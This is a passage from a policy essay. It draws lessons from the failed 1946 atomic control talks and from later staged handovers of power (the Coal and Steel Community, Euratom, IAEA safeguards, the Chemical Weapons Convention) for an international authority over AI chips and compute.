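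A census of AI chips would be similarly lopsided. The largest American data centres are already public knowledge, while estimates of the chips smuggled into China vary widely. A full declaration would therefore reveal much more about China's position than about America's. If the United States kept free use of all its chips during the census, Beijing could make the same complaint as Wallace.

### Disarmament first or control first

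Gromyko's plan reversed the order. States would first sign a treaty that banned making, possessing and using atomic weapons, and would destroy existing bombs within three months of its taking effect. Only the United States had any bombs at the time. States would consider measures to make sure that everyone obeyed the treaty only after these steps. Each country would punish violations under its own laws.

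Banning the bomb before agreeing on controls would have given the Soviet Union a hidden veto of its own. Once the American bombs were gone, Moscow could have refused to agree on inspection, or talked about it for years, while its scientists kept working. Wu notes that the Soviet Union itself recognised that a ban did not guarantee a second agreement on controls.

By July 1946, the question of whether the ban or the controls should come first was at the top of the UN Atomic Energy Commission's list of disagreements. The chairman of its working committee asked whether governments should negotiate a treaty that only outlawed atomic weapons, or make the ban part of a general plan with an effective system of controls. Most members chose the general plan. In its December report, the commission considered a ban essential, but found that a ban alone could neither ensure that atomic energy was used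 only for peaceful purposes nor protect states that complied from those that did not.

This view had a strong technical basis, since a country with a peaceful programme could give up its bombs and keep nearly everything it needed to make more. The same fact weakens the American complaint about Gromyko's three months, at least slightly. The Soviet delegates agreed that nobody should destroy the nuclear fuel inside the bombs, so the United States would have kept the fuel and its expertise, and could have rebuilt some weapons if the Soviet Union refused controls. But it would have lost time and readiness, and Bush's argument about the size of the two armies explains why few people in Washington would take that risk.

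The disagreement extended to vocabulary, and the members could not agree on what "destruction" meant. The first report had called for the "disposal" of atomic weapons, which meant taking the bombs apart and putting the fuel to peaceful use. In 1947 the Soviet delegation wanted the commission's text to call for their "destruction" instead, but its amendment had no provision for the fuel. The American delegate replied that the fuel was the real danger and that the issue was who would control it. The Soviet delegate refused to discuss control apart from destruction.

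Each government's reasons were sensible from its own position. Soviet delegates asked what assurance they had that the Americans would destroy their bombs after everyone else had accepted controls. The United States answered that it would do so when the safeguards in operation clearly gave security to all participating states. This condition had no date, no measurable test and, at first, no one assigned to decide whether it had been met. In October 1946 Baruch asked why America alone should disarm for the sake of good will. Truman had put it more bluntly in a letter to him that July, writing that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm against it.

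The Soviet position changed in one respect. At the 1948 General Assembly, Andrei Vyshinsky offered to let the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, which dealt with the question of which should come first, at least on paper. But he still rejected the majority's system of control, and the offer led to no agreement.

### Who would declare a stage complete

Any condition for moving forward gives power to whoever decides whether the parties have met it. The consultants had suggested that the Authority might certify its own progress on raw materials. It would have known the facts best, but it would also have had a reason to report success, which would bring it new powers. Gromyko's three-month deadline required no such decision, but without inspectors nobody could have known whether any bombs remained hidden.

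The majority on the UN Atomic Energy Commission wanted the commission itself to decide when one stage had ended and the next should begin. Its first report recommended that the treaty contain the whole programme and a schedule for carrying out the transition in stages, in an agreed order, under the commission's supervision. The aim was to make the change as fast as possible, "with safety and equity to all".

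On paper this also limited the United States, since the commission could have decided that it was time for the Americans to hand over a plant or stop making bombs. In practice the arrangement favoured the United States, because the commission decided by majority and ten of its twelve members had just supported a plan based on the American proposals. Unless the treaty changed the voting rules, the Soviet Union could expect to lose any close argument about whether its disclosures were complete or whether American disarmament was due.

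The commission voted at the end of December 1946, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that the Soviet Union abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The recommendations did call for a treaty prohibiting the manufacture, possession and use of atomic weapons, but they did not specify when the prohibition would bind the United States, so the objection was essentially about timing.

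The two abstentions were enough to stop the plan. Under the recommendations, the system would start only after the states it needed to succeed had ratified the treaty, and nobody thought it could succeed without the Soviet Union.

The ten supporters had not agreed on a schedule either. The commission's report lists the transition provisions among the important questions it had considered only in broad outline. In its third and last report, in May 1948, the commission repeated the 1946 passage on stages word for word and said that adding detail was useless until members agreed on the basic principles of control. The General Assembly asked for more discussions, which ended in November 1949 without a result. In more than three years of talks, the commission never agreed on a timetable that matched particular Soviet disclosures with particular American transfers.

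### Whether the order of the steps caused the failure

There is a reasonable case that it did. The two governments quarrelled openly about what should come first, and each proposed an order under which the other would take the early risks. Zaidi and Dafoe count this among the fundamental obstacles to arms control, because every stage helps one side more than the other, and the stages are even harder to balance when the sides disagree about how large the advantages are. They argue that it was difficult to find any transition that left both countries secure when only one had bombs.

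American policy made the problem worse. According to the Department of Energy, officials argued among themselves about the Security Council veto but did not consider concessions on the main proposal, including its staged exchange of information and control. American officials could think of concessions to make earlier in the sequence, such as Stimson's mutual halt and Bush and Groves's bars of explosive material. Offering one of them in return for the survey of ore would at least have shown whether the Soviet objection was to the order of the steps.

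Evidence from the Soviet side suggests that a different order of steps would not have won Stalin's agreement. Historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite believe that he was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He also opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and every version of the majority plan required them. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference or control. Lindsay concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

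This evidence is not conclusive. Sobolev's remark comes from one private conversation, recorded by an American, and Gromyko was speaking long after the event. Stalin's refusal may also have been partly a response to American policy, since he had little reason to stop while the United States kept its weapons and set no date for giving them up. But the order of the steps was probably not the main obstacle. In its 1948 offer, Moscow agreed, at least formally, that the ban and the controls could begin together, and the two sides still disagreed about what the controls should be.

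The Americans were not much more committed than the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it once had and, like the Soviet government, continued the talks for their propaganda value. Baruch and his team would support only an agreement that required no substantial American compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe think that several causes were each enough to make the talks fail, and they doubt that better policymaking would have changed the result. A different outcome would have required a much larger change, such as in the balance of military power or the conflict of interests in Europe and Asia.

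On this evidence, the American and Soviet governments expressed their distrust by disputing the order of the steps, because demanding that the other side go first was easier to defend in public than refusing outright. The order itself was probably not why the plans failed. A better sequence can help two governments that would both accept the final arrangement but fear the transition to it. In 1946 the American government probably would not have accepted that arrangement, and Stalin was quite unlikely to. The consultants' worry that a schedule would look like an accusation seems minor in comparison, since Baruch's vague stages did no better than Gromyko's exact ones.

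The stages were based on the theory that success in one would create the confidence for the next. That theory was never tested, because the parties did not begin even the first stage. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, so the final step that Washington kept postponing, giving up its bombs, became larger every year. The negotiators had been trying to agree on when the American monopoly would end. The Soviet Union ended it by testing its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped less than three months later.

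## Staged handovers that were carried out

In May 1950, six months after the atomic energy talks ended, the French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed placing French and West German coal and steel under a common authority. The plan took effect. In later decades, governments also handed over some of their powers over nuclear fuel and toxic chemicals, again in stages.

| Case | Powers transferred | Timetable | What opened the next step | Main failure |
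|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and Steel Community | Information, levies, price rules, quotas in a crisis | Six months of preparation, five years of transition | Notice from the new authority, with a time limit | Governments refused it crisis powers in 1959 |
| Euratom | Sole right to sign supply contracts, legal title to fissile material | Agency at work from 1960, review after seven years | A decision by the member governments | The governments never completed the review, and France bypassed the agency |
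| Nuclear safeguards | Accounting and inspection, later wider access | Single facilities from 1959, all declared material from the 1970s, wider access from 1997 | A new agreement with each state | Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations, supervised destruction, inspection of industry | Ten years, with a percentage due at each deadline | Fixed dates | Russia and the United States finished 5 and 11 years after the last permitted date |

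### Coal and steel

Western Europe needed coal and steel to rebuild, and Germany would have needed them to rearm. During the occupation an International Ruhr Authority supervised German heavy industry, but by 1949 the United States planned to restore a largely sovereign German state, as Alter and Steinberg explain in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (2007). Schuman's plan offered West Germany an equal place in a common body instead. West Germany's consent was much easier to get because the country was giving up powers it had not yet fully regained.

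Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* in April 1951. It created a High Authority of nine members, who could not take instructions from any government or hold an interest in a coal or steel business. Its decisions were binding. It could demand information from companies, check it, and fine those that knowingly gave false answers. It could tax coal and steel production at up to 1 percent of its value, or more if two thirds of the Council of Ministers, which represented the governments, agreed.

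The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community did not own any mines or mills, and it had little power over new ones. It could make companies submit their investment plans in advance, but its objection was binding only if a project depended on subsidies or other help that the treaty prohibited. Even then, the company could go ahead with its own money.

Under the treaty, if the Council could not agree unanimously on how to share out coal and steel in a serious shortage, the High Authority would divide them among the member states itself. In a slump, the High Authority could set production quotas only with the Council's agreement. Disagreement among governments would therefore let the High Authority act alone in a shortage but stop it from setting quotas in a slump. According to Alter and Steinberg, Jean Monnet, the French official who drafted the treaty, had shortages in mind.

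The *Convention containing the Transitional Provisions*, which accompanied the treaty, set the order of the handover. The High Authority could collect information and make studies as soon as it was established. It was to survey the industry during a preparatory period and take over most of its other functions only when the common market opened for the product concerned. The governments kept exercising each power until the High Authority gave notice that it was ready to assume the corresponding function.

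The convention gave the High Authority, as the receiving body, the right to declare a stage complete, an idea that the American consultants had considered for atomic energy in 1946. The High Authority had six months to set up a compensation scheme for weak coal mines, and only the Council could extend that limit. The market for coal, iron ore and scrap would open when the scheme was in place, and the market for steel two months later.

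The High Authority held its first session on 10 August 1952 (Deschamps 1997, *The beginnings of the ECSC*). It opened the market for coal, iron ore and scrap on 10 February 1953. The Council set the opening of the steel market for 1 May 1953, about three weeks behind schedule. Special steels followed in August 1954.

Sources disagree about how much changed on the opening day. Alter and Steinberg call it mainly symbolic, arguing that no tariffs or quotas protected these markets at the time. The ECSC High Authority's *Activities of the Community* (1953) confirms that coal, iron ore and scrap had no customs duties, but it lists limits on coal imports and on exports of all three, which governments lifted on 10 February. Governments also ended the most obvious cases of railways charging more to carry foreign goods than domestic ones on the same lines.

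### Paying the weak producers

Belgian and Italian coal was expensive, and open competition could have closed many mines at once. The convention therefore put a levy on coal from countries whose average costs were below the Community's average. In practice this meant Germany and the Netherlands. The money helped Belgian and Italian mines, but foreign aid could never exceed what their own governments paid them. Belgium did not have to accept a fall in coal output of more than 3 percent a year as long as the Community's total output held up. Italy could keep its tariffs on steel and on coke, the processed coal that steelmakers burn, for five years. All this help shrank on a fixed schedule:

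| Year of transition | Highest levy on low-cost coal (% of receipts) | Highest Italian tariff (% of its starting level) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 90 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 75 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 55 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 30 |
| After the transition | 0 | 0 |

The High Authority could also help pay for allowances and retraining for workers who lost their jobs, normally on condition that their government contributed at least as much.

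The negotiators had allowed Belgium to keep its coal market separate during the transition, but by early 1953 the price gap had narrowed more than they expected, so Belgian coal joined the common market at once. The High Authority credited this partly to currency movements and partly to producers who cut costs because they saw competition coming. The improvement did not last, and several years later TIME reported that the Belgians had largely ignored appeals to modernise their mines and close the marginal ones. The payments made it easier for Belgium to agree to the common market but did not make its mines competitive.

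### What the High Authority could not do

Companies often ignored the pricing rules. By 1954 the High Authority admitted that most were not selling at their published prices, and it tried to legalise deviations of up to 2.5 percent. French and Italian steelmakers challenged this in the Community's court and won. Alter and Steinberg remark that only the High Authority was really held to the rules.

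In the late 1950s cheap American coal and oil created a surplus of European coal, and the High Authority asked the Council to declare a "manifest crisis" so that it could impose quotas. The Council refused on 14 May 1959. CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (1997) attributes the refusal partly to the change in French politics after 1958, which had made supranational power unwelcome in Paris, and partly to German fear of a centrally run economy. The Benelux countries voted for the plan, according to a press report reproduced in CVCE (1997). The French minister in the chair said that the Council had only declined to let the High Authority use its crisis powers and had not tried to take them away.

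Twenty-one years later, governments did accept compulsory quotas for steel, which began in October 1980. By then they had spent six years and a great deal of money trying to rescue their steel industries separately, and they agreed that capacity had to shrink. Alter and Steinberg also credit the treaty's planned expiry in 2002, which let governments grant extraordinary powers without fearing that they would become permanent.

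Alter and Steinberg conclude that the Community had little effect on the European steel industry, though they accept that it reassured Germany's neighbours. The Community received its powers almost exactly on time, but the governments found it much easier to sign over a power than to let the High Authority use it against their own producers.

### Euratom: ownership without possession

The same six states founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, which began work in January 1958. On paper, its treaty went further than the coal and steel treaty. It made special fissile material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community. It also set up a Supply Agency with the right of first refusal on ores and nuclear fuel produced in the member states, and the exclusive right to sign supply contracts for them, including contracts for imports.

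The treaty's detailed provisions undo much of this. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), a producer keeps possession of its fissile material and may use it for its own needs. Anyone who has properly acquired such material has an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards and a few other duties. The Agency may not favour one lawful use over another. If it cannot deliver in reasonable time, or can do so only at an excessive price, the Commission may let users buy directly from abroad for a year at a time.

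Euratom's ownership of nuclear material has very little effect on who may do dangerous work, unlike the ownership proposed in 1946. The Agency's right to sign contracts matters more, because it lets the Agency see each purchase and refuse it, but users usually negotiate their own terms and then send the contract to the Agency for signature. The Community owns only material that is subject to safeguards, and the treaty exempts material intended for defence from them. France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, less than four months before the Agency started work.

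The *Decision fixing the date on which the Euratom Supply Agency shall take up its duties* (1960) applied the Agency's rules in full to fissile material from 1 June 1960, but delayed two of the rules for ores and other raw materials by six months. The more important stage was to come seven years after the treaty took effect, when the Council had to either confirm the supply system as it stood or unanimously adopt new rules.

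It did neither. The Commission proposed amendments in November 1964, a month before the seven years ran out, but the governments could not agree on them. France held that the whole supply chapter had lapsed. Its atomic energy commission then dealt directly with foreign suppliers and customers, in one case importing more than 3.5 tonnes of slightly enriched uranium without going through the Agency. French lawyers also argued that the breach had no practical effect, since the other members applied the rules only as a formality.

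The Commission sued, and in *Case 7/71* (1971) the European Court of Justice rejected the French argument. It held that the member states had transferred real powers to a community of unlimited duration, and that those powers could return to them only if the treaty expressly said so, which meant a missed review was not enough. The judgment protects an authority against a government that claims its consent has expired. But it came seven years after the deadline, and it preserved a system that the governments had been unable to either confirm or replace.

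According to the European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency* page, the Agency is still the only body that can sign nuclear supply contracts in the EU, and the Commission has sided with it in the few appeals against its decisions.

### Nuclear safeguards: from one reactor to a whole country

The IAEA began with almost no automatic powers. It uses accounts and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. At first, these applied only where a state had asked for the IAEA's help or had agreed with a supplier to invite it in. The first agreement, in 1959, covered uranium for one Japanese research reactor. The IAEA's first general rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. By 1968 it had extended them to large reactors, plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, and fuel factories.

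Under this system a country could have both inspected and uninspected reactors. India's 1974 nuclear explosion used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied without IAEA safeguards.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, changed what inspectors covered by requiring every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, wherever it was. The treaty gave the original members 180 days to start negotiating an agreement with the IAEA and another 18 months to bring it into force. States that joined later also had 18 months, but missing the deadline had no automatic consequences. North Korea joined in 1985 and had no agreement in force until 1992.

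These states accepted inspectors in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Those with large nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, worked to keep the inspections narrow. Under the model agreement of 1971, each state keeps and reports accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check the figures on routine visits to agreed points within declared facilities. The system was good at finding out whether declared material had gone missing, but weak at detecting material that had never been declared.

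Iraq exploited this weakness. It was a party to the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much broader powers, granted by the UN Security Council, found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the regular inspectors had no routine right to enter.

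The IAEA already had a legal right to ask for "special inspections" beyond the declared sites, but had not used that right to look for hidden facilities. Its governing board reaffirmed the right in 1992. A year later the IAEA asked to see two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Broader routine powers came in two parts. In 1995 the board approved measures that existing agreements allowed, such as swabbing for traces of nuclear material at places inspectors already visited. The measures that needed new legal authority went into the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq. A state that accepts the protocol must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and must admit inspectors to many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice.

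The shock of Iraq made most countries willing to accept closer inspection, and more than 140 have brought the protocol into force. But the IAEA cannot force a state to accept it, and some of the states that worry inspectors most have stayed out or withdrawn their cooperation. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during disputes with other governments.

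### The Chemical Weapons Convention: percentages and dates

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it lets no member keep the weapons it bans. Each state had 30 days after joining to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, then monitored their destruction.

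The timetable for the most dangerous weapons came closer than any other to what the atomic negotiators of the 1940s had failed to write. Original members had to destroy:

- 1 percent by 29 April 2000
- 20 percent by 29 April 2002
- 45 percent by 29 April 2004
- everything by 29 April 2007, or by 29 April 2012 with the longest extension the convention allows

The slow start gave states time to build and test their destruction plants and to see whether others were doing the same. Setting the targets as percentages also made the schedule fairer to states with unequal stockpiles, because equal cuts in tonnes would have disarmed the smaller holder first. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent and the United States about 28,000. At the 45 percent mark they would have had roughly 22,000 and 15,000 tonnes left, so the gap between them would have shrunk while the ratio stayed the same.

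Russia, short of money, did not destroy the first 1 percent of its chemical weapons until 2003. The United States met the first two deadlines but then fell behind, partly because residents near the storage depots opposed incineration. Both countries obtained the full extension to 2012 but missed that deadline. By then the United States had destroyed about 90 percent of its stockpile and Russia somewhat over 60 percent. The treaty's other members let them continue, with extra reporting and visits. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

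The convention survived the delay. Inspectors had counted the declared weapons and could see them being destroyed, so other governments had good reason to see the delay as a practical problem rather than the start of a breakout. A more suspicious pair of rivals might have reacted differently.

The convention also reaches into private industry, and it sorts chemicals into classes according to how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them:

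| Class | Example | Main limit or threshold | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and close relatives, with few peaceful uses | Sarin | No country may hold more than 1 tonne in total | Strict and regular, at the few permitted facilities |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with some industrial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | For most, plants declare above 1 tonne a year | Above 10 tonnes for most, for up to 96 hours |
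| Schedule 3: chemicals made in large quantities | Phosgene, used in plastics | Plants declare above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes, for up to 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | Plants generally declare above 200 tonnes a year | By selection from 2000 onward, for up to 24 hours |

Inspectors could start visiting plants in the last class only in the fourth year, after they had gained experience with more dangerous plants. Chemical companies had taken part in the negotiations and in trial inspections, and the final text protected their trade secrets. They also had a commercial reason to support membership, because from April 2000 members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the convention. The prospect of losing this trade was one of the arguments American companies made to the Senate, which approved the convention five days before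 it took effect.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool for finding hidden weapons is the challenge inspection, which lets any member demand a visit to any site in another member state. No government asked for one in the first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW staff kept finding gaps in its declaration, and chemical attacks continued. In 2018 the members voted, over Russian opposition, to let the organisation name those responsible for such attacks. The following year, after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England, they added Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the convention began.

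### What moved the transfers forward

In the two cases with a detailed schedule, the international body could collect information first. The High Authority could question companies months before it could set a price, and the OPCW had declarations years before the first destruction deadline. The atomic plans of 1946 also began with a survey, but the Soviet Union would have received little for taking part. The later agreements gave participants something they wanted early on, such as a wider market, a fuel supply or access to nuclear technology. Even Germany, whose mines paid the levy, was escaping foreign supervision.

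Failure often led to broader powers, as it did after Iraq and Syria, but not in the coal crisis of 1959. The governments of the Six disagreed about the cause of the surplus and who should pay for it, and each still thought it could manage alone. They accepted steel quotas in 1980, after national remedies had visibly failed. A serious AI accident might also lead to rival national responses instead of a stronger international authority, especially if governments disagreed about the cause.

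The most intrusive powers also went largely unused. Governments or officials hesitated to use the Coal and Steel Community's crisis quotas, the IAEA's special inspections and the OPCW's challenge inspections against a state that might refuse. A schedule for AI compute could be complete on paper and still leave the authority unable to enter a data centre in a powerful member state. Making some intrusive inspections routine from the first stage could partly remedy this, because a request for one would not be taken as an accusation.

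### Where the comparison with AI breaks

The six founders of the Coal and Steel Community and Euratom were partners under American protection. If the High Authority had failed, France might have paid more for coal, but it would not have feared a German attack the next year. The United States and China, by contrast, would hand over inputs that each considers vital to its military position against the other.

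The Non-Proliferation Treaty included rivals, but it let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and required members without them to accept inspection. The five promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith but set no deadline, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The same bargain for compute would exempt American and Chinese data centres from inspection and cover everyone else's. Inspectors would then see only a small part of the world's AI chips, since most are in those two countries.

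The Chemical Weapons Convention is the nearest match, because it bound rivals to the same final obligation and sent inspectors into commercial plants. But chemical weapons had already lost much of their military value to the two largest holders, whereas no government wants to be rid of its best AI chips. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and make deep cuts to their stockpiles.

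The older inputs also changed slowly enough for a long timetable to make sense. The declared chemical stockpiles did not grow while Russia and the United States fell behind on destroying them, so missed deadlines did not add to the work. If the world's AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be almost 120 times as large after a five-year transition like the one for coal. An obligation to transfer 45 percent of the chips declared at the start would by then cover less than half a percent of the total.

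## Which input to control first

Uranium ore was the obvious place for the consultants of 1946 to begin, but negotiators over AI compute could start with chipmaking machines, chips, data centres or training runs. With rapid growth, a poor choice would have serious consequences.

### Five tests, and how uranium met them

A good input to control first is essential to the dangerous work, comes from few sources, and is hard to replace. Inspectors can count it, and an authority can control it without overburdening lawful users.

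Uranium had all five, as far as scientists knew in 1946. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that only the heaviest atomic nuclei split easily, and that uranium is the only natural substance that can keep a chain reaction going. According to the report, control would have been far harder if nations could soon have expected to get atomic energy "from clay or iron or some other common material". Rich uranium deposits form only in special geological conditions, so surveyors could search only limited areas. Inspectors could weigh the ore and measure its uranium content. Uranium also had few commercial uses, so control would have disturbed few businesses.

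The cost of inspections stayed low even after nuclear power became an industry. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* assumes that inspections stop the average nuclear facility for two days a year. Nuclear energy sales make up 0.4 percent of world output, so the loss is about 0.002 percent of world output (0.4 percent × 2/365).

The consultants also had to consider substitutes for uranium. Thorium is slightly more abundant and cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, but a nation that already had a fair amount of uranium could use thorium to make explosive material. Perfect control of uranium would therefore have been enough, but some uranium was likely to escape, so the consultants included thorium as a margin for error. They also considered the fusion of light nuclei and judged it impossible on earth for the foreseeable future. The United States tested a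 hydrogen bomb six years later, but that bomb needed a fission bomb to set it off, so uranium remained indispensable.

The consultants wanted a system that would probably stay valid for ten or twenty years, not forever, and they expected that adding another material to a working system would be easier than setting up the first one. AI chips should only have to meet the same standard.

### Nine candidates

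*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies four similar tests to AI inputs: whether outsiders can detect the input, whether its holder can keep others from using it, whether anyone can measure it, and how few suppliers it has. Compute rates high on all four. Data, algorithms, skilled people and finished models each rate high on one at most, mainly because information is easy to copy and talent is hard to measure.

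"Compute" still covers a long chain of goods and activities. The ratings in the table below are judgments, and the ownership figure is Epoch AI's. Nvidia's share and the number of American data centres come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The number of host countries comes from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency.

| Input | Indispensable? | Sources or holders | Easy to count? | Hard to replace? | Burden on lawful users |
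|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | For the best chips | ASML alone makes extreme ultraviolet machines | Yes, they are few and huge | Yes, for years | High, since they also make phone and computer chips |
| Fabrication | Yes | TSMC makes nearly all AI chips | Yes, fewer than 20 plants matter | Yes, for years | Low for records, high for quotas |
| Advanced memory and packaging | For the best chips | Three main memory makers; TSMC leads in packaging | Yes, at the factory | Yes, but China is catching up | Moderate |
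| New chips | Yes | Nvidia designed over 60% of the world's AI compute | Yes, at the factory | Yes, for now | Low for records, high for limits on use |
| Existing chips | Yes, until newer ones outnumber them | Five companies own 71% | Only those with known owners | By newer chips | High, since owners rely on them |
| Data centres | Yes, though small ones can work together | 5,427 of all kinds in the US; 32 countries host AI sites | Large ones only | Partly | Moderate, with risks to secrets |
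| Electricity | Yes | Very many suppliers | Yes, but not the AI share | No | Very high |
| Training runs | For new models | A few developers, nearly all American or Chinese | Only with access to the chips | Partly, by splitting runs | Low if only large runs count |
| Finished models | Yes | A few developers, then anyone with a copy | No | No, copies are nearly free | High |

The AI compute supply chain has the fewest suppliers at the chip manufacturing stage. Only one company makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which are used to make advanced chips. By comparison, each dual-use good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which states coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

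TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), and its share of AI chips is higher still. But Intel and Samsung both had products of the newest, "2-nanometre" generation on the market in early 2026, months before TSMC's first was due (TechInsights, *McClean Report May 2026*, 2026). SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is closing in on Samsung in revenue (TrendForce, *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26*, 2026), though revenue from ordinary chips is weak evidence about who can make the best ones.

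Memory currently limits Huawei more than any other input. Epoch AI estimates that the company's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Sources disagree about how long this limit will last. In late 2025, *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* placed the three leading memory makers more than two generations ahead of CXMT, their main Chinese competitor. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China only one generation behind, with CXMT shipping memory in 2026 equivalent to what SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024. If Futurum is right, an authority that controlled only memory might lose its leverage within a few years.

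An authority could still use data on memory and packaging to check the figures for chips. IDC (2026) puts TSMC's monthly target for its main packaging method at 125,000 wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database that already estimates how much of the world's advanced memory and packaging the leading chip designers use. If a designer declared far fewer chips than the memory it bought could supply, inspectors would know to question that designer.

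### Chips as the uranium of AI

Comparisons with nuclear technology are common in this field, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes one of the most direct comparisons, proposing that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. The argument has three premises. The first is that the amount of compute largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects the force of a bomb. The second is that chips are as difficult to produce as enriched uranium. The third is that governments can control chips because, unlike algorithms and data, they are physical objects.

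For the first premise, *Superintelligence Strategy* cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train models and their scores on standard tests. This somewhat overstates the case, because developers were also improving their algorithms and data while they were buying more chips. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), thanks to careful data selection and similar methods. Those benchmarks don't measure all of a model's abilities, but the result shows that compute and capability are only loosely linked.

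*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also corrects its own physical comparison between chips and uranium. A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, because it does the processing. The output is a model, and a thief who copies the model can use it without repeating the training. Nuclear history has no close parallel, since states that obtained bomb designs often still failed to build bombs because they lacked the material. Controlling chips can therefore prevent someone from making a dangerous model, but it does much less once a copy has leaked.

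Unlike uranium deposits, chip factories can also be built in new countries. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the present concentration is temporary and that AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium. China is trying to end its dependence on foreign chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has spoken of a network of more than 2,000 companies working toward over 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. But ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and a concentration that lasts ten years would meet the consultants' standard. Inspectors could also record every chip at the known plant where it is made, which they can't do for uranium ore still in the ground.

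The ageing of chips partly helps the authority. Uranium keeps its value for a bomb-maker almost indefinitely, while AI chips last for several years, though how many is disputed. Hidden chips that inspectors missed in the first count would wear out, and they would make up a smaller share of the world's compute each year. But old chips do not slow down, and better algorithms make them more useful. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, 5,000 hidden H100s that still worked after three years could train a model that would require 135,000 today.

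Chips improve steadily, while a kilogram of fissile uranium contains the same energy every year. Nvidia's next platform, the VR200, should handle 2.2 times as much agent work per chip as the GB300, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. A treaty that capped the number of chips would therefore allow more computing power with each generation. The cap would have to be in units of computing power, and negotiators would need to agree on how to revise those units.

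Better algorithms are the biggest weakness in the comparison with uranium. A better bomb design can save some uranium, but physics sets a minimum, and nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI compute. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, with fewer than 10^23 operations, far fewer than a leading language model needs. If a specialised model trained with that little compute were dangerous, few chip controls would cover it. Controls matter more for the best general models, because developers with the most chips can use new algorithms too, and so train more capable models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* accordingly suggests that chip controls may do more to delay the spread of a capability than to prevent it.

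A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that AI also differs from nuclear technology in lacking a sharp line between civil and military programmes, although both need finite physical inputs. The 1946 consultants saw no such line in nuclear technology. It looks clearer now partly because of decades of inspection and rules on enrichment, and limits on the size of training runs might in time create a similar line for AI.

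### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

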